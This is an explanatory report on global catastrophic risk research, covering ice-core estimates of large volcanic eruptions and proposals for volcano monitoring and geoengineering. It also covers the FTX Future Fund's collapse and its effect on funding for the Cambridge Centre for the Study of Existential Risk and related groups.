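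To estimate the effect on food, Cassidy and Mani used a study of a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan. In its model, 1.8 °C of cooling and 8% less rain and snow for five years reduced world crop production by 11%. They think an eruption like Rinjani's would change the weather about as much. They also cite research suggesting that global warming could strengthen the cooling from large tropical eruptions by as much as 60%.

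### Where the one in six comes from

The estimate is based on sulphate in polar ice. In *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism during the last glacial*, Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022) used three ice cores from Greenland and three from Antarctica, covering 60,000 to 9,000 years ago. They estimated the normal background of sulphate and looked for spikes well above it. They added up the sulphate in each spike and corrected for the flow of the ice, which has thinned some of the oldest layers to a twentieth of their original thickness. By matching spikes at the two poles, they found 85 eruptions that had spread sulphate over both hemispheres. They estimated that 69 of these had released more sulphur than Tambora.

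The poles could not be matched for about 8,000 years of the record, which left 43,000 years. Sixty-nine eruptions in that time is 1.6 per thousand years, or one every 625 years. If eruptions happen at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in *t* years, with an average gap of *T* years, is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

The rate from the ice gives a 15% chance of an eruption in a century, or about one in seven. Cassidy told Leffer that he reached one in six by adding a one-in-150 chance of a magnitude 8 eruption. But that sum is closer to one in seven, and the 69 eruptions already include the very largest, so he counted those twice. A one-in-six chance would mean an eruption about every 550 years and a 14% chance of seeing one in an 80-year life, compared with 12% at the rate from the ice.

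That difference is small compared with the disagreement between records. Lin and colleagues cite two other ice-core studies and the geological databases, while Cassidy and Mani cite a statistical model of the rock record. The formula turns each rate into a chance per century:

| Record | Average gap | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ice from both poles, last 2,500 years | 500 years | 18% |
| Ice from both poles, 60,000 to 9,000 years ago | 625 years | 15% |
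| Antarctic ice, roughly the last 11,000 years | 1,000 years | 10% |
| Rock, statistical model (95% interval) | 1,200 years (680 to 2,100) | 8% (5% to 14%) |
| Rock, databases for the last 125,000 years | 3,300 years | 3% |

The databases almost certainly give too low a rate, because erosion has removed old deposits and geologists have not found all the rest. But the 69 eruptions in the ice record are those that released more sulphur than Tambora, whatever their magnitude, while the databases rank eruptions by how much rock they produced. When the University of Cambridge announced that magnitude 7 eruptions happen twice as often as scientists had thought, it seems to have compared a count based on sulphur with one based on rock.

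The ice-core estimate is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues give an uncertainty of 26% to 40% for a single deposit in a single core. Even with perfect measurements, luck alone could have moved a count of 69 to anywhere between about 54 and 87, which corresponds to a chance of 12% to 18% per century. The period they studied also includes the end of the ice age, when melting ice sheets may have set off more very large eruptions in the north. A chance of 10% to 18% per century is therefore reasonable for an eruption that cools the climate as much as Tambora did. One in six is probably too high for an eruption of magnitude 7, measured by erupted mass, because it lies above the rock model's whole interval. Sulphur is the better measure of the danger to harvests, as Cassidy and Mani argued, but mass matters more for the danger from ash to roofs and power lines.

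Cassidy and Mani's case is about global catastrophic risk, and neither thinks such an eruption would end humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the existential risk from eruptions at one in 10,000 this century, and they declined to replace his figure until they better understood how an eruption might bring down civilisation. In a later forum reply, Cassidy agreed that the risk of extinction from eruptions alone is extremely low, but he objected that a critic had calculated it from a single new climate paper.

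### The cost, and the comparison with asteroids

Cassidy told Leffer that a magnitude 6 eruption could do up to about $7 trillion of damage, and that a magnitude 7 would also cost several trillion. He said this comes to about $1 billion a year when spread over the 600 years or so between magnitude 7 eruptions, a figure that he and Mani also gave in *Nature* as a minimum. That figure is very cautious, because $7 trillion over 625 years is about $11 billion a year. If the damage averages $11 billion a year, a programme costing $50 million a year would need to prevent only about half of one per cent of it to pay for itself, though nobody has shown how much it would prevent.

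Mani said in the University of Cambridge announcement that a magnitude 7 eruption would have similar effects on the climate to the impact of an asteroid one kilometre wide, but is hundreds of times more likely than an asteroid or comet strike. Asteroid defence receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while there is no coordinated global programme for volcanoes. In 2021, NASA launched a $300 million mission to test whether a spacecraft could nudge an asteroid off course.

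This comparison shows that governments have not matched their spending to the risks. An extra dollar would not necessarily do more good on volcanoes than on asteroids, though, because a spacecraft can deflect an asteroid but nobody can stop an eruption. The best reply to this objection is that much of the preparation would also help with smaller eruptions, which happen far more often.

Smaller eruptions can also do global damage if they happen near vital trade routes, cables or air corridors. In 2021 Mani, Asaf Tzachor and a colleague identified seven "pinch points" where active volcanoes lie close to these. One is the Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and Indonesia, where an eruption of magnitude 3 to 6 could interrupt shipping and set off the kind of risk cascade that Kemp and his colleagues wanted scientists to study.

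### Finding, watching and preparing

The first proposal is to find the dangerous volcanoes. The ice shows that an eruption happened but seldom which volcano erupted. The University of Cambridge reported 97 large eruptions in 60,000 years, almost the same rate as Lin's, and said scientists know the locations of only a handful. Cassidy and Mani want more cores from lake beds and the sea floor, especially in Southeast Asia. A volcano that has been quiet for a long time can still be dangerous. By Cassidy's later figures, about three-quarters of eruptions the size of El Chichón's, which killed thousands of people in Mexico in 1982, followed at least a century of quiet.

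The second is better monitoring. Only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and only a third of those data have reached the global database of volcanic unrest. Volcanologists have asked for a dedicated satellite for more than twenty years. Einat Lev of Columbia University, who was not involved in the commentary, told Eos that such missions would be a game changer, because some volcanoes change over weeks and others over decades.

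Monitoring already saves lives. In the Nautilus interview, Cassidy mentioned the evacuation of 25,000 people before Merapi erupted in Indonesia in 2010, and of 20,000 in the Caribbean the day before an explosive eruption in 2021. But he said volcanologists are much better at predicting that an eruption is coming than how large or explosive it will be. This is a serious weakness for a magnitude 7 eruption, because a government would have to move millions of people knowing that the eruption might turn out to be modest.

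Preparedness depends less on forecasts. Cassidy and Mani point to St Vincent, where a programme taught adults and children what to expect and where to go. They also suggest "nowcasting", which means using satellites to track ash during an eruption and messaging people downwind to clear it off their roofs before the roofs collapse. Cassidy told Leffer that governments should agree in advance not to ban food exports after a large eruption. This may be the most useful idea for the worst case, because it needs no new science and most of the people going hungry would live far from the volcano.

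### Volcano geoengineering

The last and most controversial proposals are for *volcano geoengineering*, which means deliberately altering a volcano, or the effects of its eruption, to reduce the harm or exploit the volcano. One approach would be to counter the cooling. Aircraft might release a substance that makes the sulphate particles clump together and fall out sooner, or governments might release short-lived warming gases for a few years. The other approach would be to drill into or near the magma so that gas escapes and the eventual eruption is less explosive.

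In *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering*, Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani (2023) acknowledge that removing the sulphate quickly could change the climate abruptly, with uneven effects between regions, and could concentrate acid rain on particular soils and water supplies. They reply that the sulphate will fall anyway, and that modelling could show whether faster removal does more good than harm. The cooling lasts only a few years, so if researchers began developing a method after the eruption, it would probably come too late.

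The case against drilling is stronger. The US Geological Survey says that minerals would quickly seal any hole near the magma under Yellowstone. It adds that if there were enough magma to erupt, releasing pressure could make an eruption more likely, because a fall in pressure helps drive magma upwards. Cassidy and colleagues answer that drillers looking for geothermal energy have hit magma by accident five times, in Iceland, Hawaii and Kenya, without causing an eruption. They concede that these cases are unlikely to be representative, and Cassidy had told Leffer that the pockets were tiny compared with the bodies that feed large eruptions. Modelling suggests that drilling alone is unlikely to start an eruption, but that cooling a magma body quickly might.

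Earlier interventions have a mixed record. In 1919, an eruption of Kelud in Indonesia sent mudflows from its crater lake that killed more than 5,000 people. Engineers then drained most of the lake through tunnels, and the mudflows of 1951 were much smaller. But the 1951 eruption blocked the tunnels and deepened the crater, the lake refilled, and the next mudflows killed 300 people in 1966. The most successful intervention was at Lake Nyos in Cameroon, where a cloud of carbon dioxide from the lake killed 1,700 people in 1986. Over three decades, engineers removed the dangerous gas from Nyos and a neighbouring lake, starting with a garden hose and moving to larger pipes. Interventions on a magma body would be harder to test this gradually, and a failed one could be far worse.

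Cassidy and colleagues conclude that these methods are too risky to use soon, and argue only for research under strict rules. They suggest uninhabited volcanic islands as test sites, but note that many have rich wildlife. Their case for research is defensible for laboratory work and models, but experiments on real volcanoes are harder to justify. If a volcano happened to erupt after an experiment, it would be difficult to show that the experiment hadn't caused it, and people have already blamed geothermal drilling for eruptions in the Philippines.

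### From 2022 to 2026

The press covered the commentary widely. The ethics paper also drew attention, and CSER's *Should we geoengineer volcanoes?* (2023) records an interview with BBC Future. The policy response has been much smaller. The UN's disaster-risk office rates eruptions and their gases among the five hazards most likely to escalate, as Cassidy and Mani point out in *The Global Volcano Risk Alliance Charity*. But the rating doesn't fund monitoring, and no evidence links it to the commentary. In a later article carried by The Wire, Cassidy wrote that scientists still had no global system for anticipating or managing these risks. He noted that Mount Etna alone had been the subject of more studies than the 160 volcanoes of Indonesia, the Philippines and Vanuatu combined.

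The drilling has also been delayed. *Huge volcanic eruptions* gave 2024 as the planned date for drilling into a magma pocket at Krafla, in Iceland, to build a long-term observatory. By October 2024 the start had moved to 2026, according to the Himalaya Times (2024). In January 2026 the observatory was still a plan, according to *Deep Dive* (2026), published by LMU, the Munich university whose volcanologist Yan Lavallée leads the research. The project had secured two years of financing from the Icelandic government and two energy companies, but Krafla Magma Testbed, the organisation behind it, was still hoping to meet investors and partners at a geothermal congress that June. The project is meant for research and energy, so even a successful borehole would not test whether anyone can make a large eruption safer.

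Mani later wrote a survey of natural catastrophic risks with the palaeontologist Doug Erwin and Lindley Johnson, a former head of NASA's asteroid defence office. She and Cassidy also founded the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, a charity that Cassidy introduced on the forum on 20 October 2025. They still used the one-in-six figure. The charity works on education, international coordination and advice to governments, which were the cheaper and less speculative half of the 2022 proposals. Its founders were trying to raise £85,400.

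## The FTX collapse and the funding of existential-risk research

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. It was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and most of its money came from the exchange's 30-year-old founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Its staff aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in the first year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). In about four months of 2022, the fund made 102 grants of between $50,000 and $500,000, and 41 larger ones. The £85,400 that Cassidy and Mani's charity was trying to raise in 2025 would have been a modest request at that time.

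### How the fund gave money away

By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. By September it had committed more than $160 million. The June total breaks down as follows:

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff recommendations | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 |
| Regrants | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |

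For the open call, the staff published a list of projects they wanted to see, advertised it heavily on Twitter and gave people three weeks to apply. More than 1,700 applied, and about 4% of them received funding. The staff thought the call had gone somewhat worse than expected and did not plan a second round in the next few months.

The fund's more unusual experiment was regranting, in which it gave over 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on projects they thought promising. It hoped that these regrantors would know about good projects that its own staff would never hear of. Regrantors sent each proposal to the staff, who checked it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how well they chose. It did not publish their names. Some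 readers of the Effective Altruism Forum thought that a public list would bring regrantors constant flattery and cold emails, while others worried that secrecy made favouritism harder to spot.

Even so, more than half of the money went to grants that the staff themselves recommended. The largest published grants were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants itself, and almost $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. Grants to build up effective altruism came to $34 million, more than the fund spent on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million) or on AI ($20 million).

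*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* repeated a much larger figure, a New York Times estimate that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations working on AI. But about $500 million of that was a single investment in the AI company Anthropic, so the total is a poor measure of what researchers stood to lose.

### The collapse

In early November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in FTT, a token that FTX had created. If FTX got into trouble, those tokens would be worth very little. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them all. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November (Fortune, 2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

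The philosopher William MacAskill was one of five people who signed the letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*. Halstead had written his climate review for MacAskill's book on longtermism. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could no longer process grants, had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and expected many committed grants to go unpaid. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars of customers' money to cover Alameda's losses. He denied it, but a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

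The $132 million was the value of awards, and *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists* (Service, 2022) pointed out that week that outsiders did not know how much of it had reached the recipients. People still waiting for their money had probably lost it. Those who already had it might have to give it back, and some had spent it.

### What the centre stood to lose

The fund's published grants include none to CSER itself. The centre's name appears in them because Cecil Abungu, a visiting researcher there, was to receive $160,000 to write a book on longtermist currents in historical African thought. His grant made up about 0.1% of the fund's June total.

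The centre may have benefited indirectly. The fund awarded $100,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to help it hire a second operations employee. This charity handles practical work for university research groups, which have included CSER. CSER could also have received a private gift, since the fund published only some of its grants. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, noted that Bankman-Fried had paid for some projects in the field directly. But there is no evidence that CSER received such a gift.

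CSER does not appear to have made any public statement about FTX. GCRI argued in its own statement that some sources of money are ethically and legally better than others. Topos Institute's *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) announced that the institute had declined its funding from the foundation. CSER had no known grant to return, which may explain its silence, but a research centre in this field could still have been expected to comment on the failure of one of the field's largest funders.

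Two other people at Cambridge had more at stake, though neither of their awards was to CSER. The fund had awarded Gabriel Recchia $380,000 to train versions of GPT-3, an early language model, to find flaws in other models' arguments, and to test whether this helped non-experts judge those arguments. Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science that October, was counting on $158,000. Howcroft reports that Kettnaker needed about £27,000 a year for fees and £18,000 to live on, and that none of the money had arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He could not, and left the next day with his place on hold.

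The centre's known funding came from sources other than FTX. By June 2022 it had received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER. Earlier research grants included one from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit Tallinn also co-founded, paid for the director's post that CSER advertised in July 2022. According to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), it made a $1 million grant to the centre, and its support over the previous year funded the post for five years.

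Some of this money also came from cryptocurrency. The Future of Life Institute owes most of its wealth to a 2021 gift of digital tokens from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. But the institute had already received the tokens and could sell them, whereas many of the Future Fund's grantees had only a promise, which became worthless when the donor went bankrupt.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, was more exposed than CSER and cut its 2023 budget by 30%. CSER kept recruiting a director through the winter of the collapse. It may still have suffered indirectly, because grantees who had lost FTX funding were applying to the same few remaining donors, but nobody has published figures to show this.

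### The argument about concentrated money

In January 2023 a group of effective altruists anonymously posted a long essay, *Doing EA Better*, on the forum. *Doing EA Better* argued that a movement funded by a few very rich people will drift towards ideas those people like, even if no donor forbids anything. Researchers know who decides on grants, so they choose their subjects accordingly and soften their criticism, and after a few years the people who think differently have left or never joined. The group wanted many more people to take part in funding decisions and suggested awarding some grants by lottery among proposals that had passed a basic check.

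People had made this complaint before the collapse, including Luke Kemp of CSER. In December 2021, he and Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford published a critique of the field's methods. Cremer wrote at the time that some senior scholars had tried to stop them, fearing that criticism of leading effective altruists would lead to a loss of funding.

The Future Fund's own grants are some evidence that it was open to criticism. It put up $100,000 in prizes for critiques of effective altruism and paid one researcher $46,000 to study criticisms of the movement. Abungu's book would have taken longtermism well outside its usual sources. The anonymous group's answer was that the movement welcomes criticism of its details much more readily than criticism of its foundations or of who holds power in it. That is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of the proposals people decided not to write.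 The best evidence for the claim is testimony like Cremer's, which shows that people feared for their funding but not that funders punished anyone. Kemp kept publishing at CSER and went on to lead "Climate Endgame".

Defenders of the movement said that Bankman-Fried was responsible for the fraud and that outsiders could hardly have seen it coming. Investors and regulators had missed it too. Readers argued about this in the comments on the letter from Beckstead and colleagues. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among Alameda's early staff, wrote that a large group of them had left together in 2018. He said they had complained of reckless risks, poor control over money and a failure to separate investors' funds from the firm's own, and that leading effective altruists had heard about it. An anonymous commenter who had left at that time called parts of this inaccurate and denied any "elaborate conspiracy".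 Another former employee thought the fraud was entirely in character for Bankman-Fried, but admitted to having liked him at first and noticed nothing wrong.

Vaughan did not claim that anybody at the fund knew of a fraud, and the defenders are probably right that nobody did. But the case against concentrated funding does not depend on anyone foreseeing a crime, because a crypto fortune can also disappear legally when prices fall. Suppose that any large donor has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. A field with a single donor then has a 10% chance of losing all its funding. With four equal donors who fail independently, it has about a 5% chance of losing at least half its funding and a 0.01% chance of losing it all. The average loss is the same in both cases, but total loss is far less likely with four donors, a distinction that should have been familiar to a field that studies tail risks,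 meaning unlikely outcomes far worse than the expected one.

In practice, donors do not fail independently, because most of the field's large donors made their fortunes in technology, and those fortunes tend to fall together, as many did in 2022. Regranting did not reduce this risk either, since all the money still came from one man, though it partly met the worry about narrow ideas by letting a hundred more people choose projects.

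### Repayment and replacement

In February 2023 FTX's new managers asked everyone who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and warned that FTX might sue. Howcroft explains that a bankrupt American company can demand the return of payments it made in the 90 days before it filed, in this case from mid-August 2022. It can also reclaim gifts it made while insolvent, going back two years or more, so earlier grants were not necessarily safe. FTX had until November 2024 to bring such claims.

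Mark Felger, an American lawyer, told Howcroft in April 2023 that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait. Larger recipients were less able to do so. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to pay the bankrupt estate about $27 million, all that its British and American branches had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

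Some grantees decided to give up the money before anyone could compel them to. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what their designers intend, had received $1.25 million. *Funding from FTX* (2022) explains that ARC now thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, whatever the law said, and would set it aside to return. ARC called the decision easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were ready to replace the money. A student who had already paid a year's rent out of a grant was in a much harder position. The moral case for returning grants later changed too; in October 2024 a court approved a plan to repay most customers in full with interest, though at the low crypto prices of November 2022.

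In November 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), already the largest funder in effective altruism, invited grantees stranded by FTX's collapse to apply for funding. This rescued some projects but made the field, which had just lost one dominant donor, more dependent on the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who supply most of Open Philanthropy's money.

### The centre after 2022

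The new director, Matthew Connelly, arrived in July 2023. He was a historian at Columbia University who had run a research programme on planetary threats and used data science to study state secrecy (CSER, 2023). He had also written *Fatal Misconception*, a critical history of the campaign against population growth.

In March 2024 Connelly was the first to sign *Essential Principles for Long-Term Survival*, a statement published by CSER (2024). The 27 signatories included Kemp, Belfield, Christian Ruhl, the philosopher Toby Ord and all three of the centre's founders. They called for openness and accountability from anyone who speaks about catastrophe with the authority of science, and for everyone affected by a risk to have a say in the response. They also warned against neglecting present injustice for the sake of the distant future.

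The statement does not mention FTX, effective altruism or money, although its demand for wider participation resembles the one in *Doing EA Better*. Its examples of experts doing harm are the false predictions of mass famine and the fear that humanity would "degenerate", which led to campaigns against people's right to have children. Connelly had published his book on that history in 2008, and Burgess and colleagues had used some of it against "Climate Endgame" in 2022. His work is a better-documented source for the statement than the FTX collapse is.

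Connelly left after about a year and a half to become vice dean for AI initiatives at Columbia. The advertisement for his successor, *Director (Fixed term)*, offered an initial one-year term from January 2025. The centre hoped to use that year to make the case for a permanent post, which would depend on the success of its new master's degree in global risk and resilience. The advertisement does not link these terms to FTX, and the centre's place in the university had been uncertain since long before the Future Fund existed.

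S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, took over in March 2025. Her predecessor had begun talks with Carl Feinberg, an American software entrepreneur and friend of Martin Rees, that led to a multi-million-dollar endowment for a professorship at the centre. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* quotes Rees calling the gift a step towards making CSER a permanent part of the university. An endowment is more secure than an annual grant because the university invests the capital and pays the professor from the returns, so the post does not depend on what later happens to the donor. The endowment covers only one post, and the centre must still raise money for its other researchers.

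Amadae was still director in 2026, when the centre published a free textbook on nuclear weapons with colleagues in Helsinki. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former executive director, now runs a programme on the risks and governance of advanced AI that CSER shares with another Cambridge centre, according to CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. In September 2026 the University of Cambridge opened applications for a PhD in global risk and resilience. The first students are due to start in October 2027.
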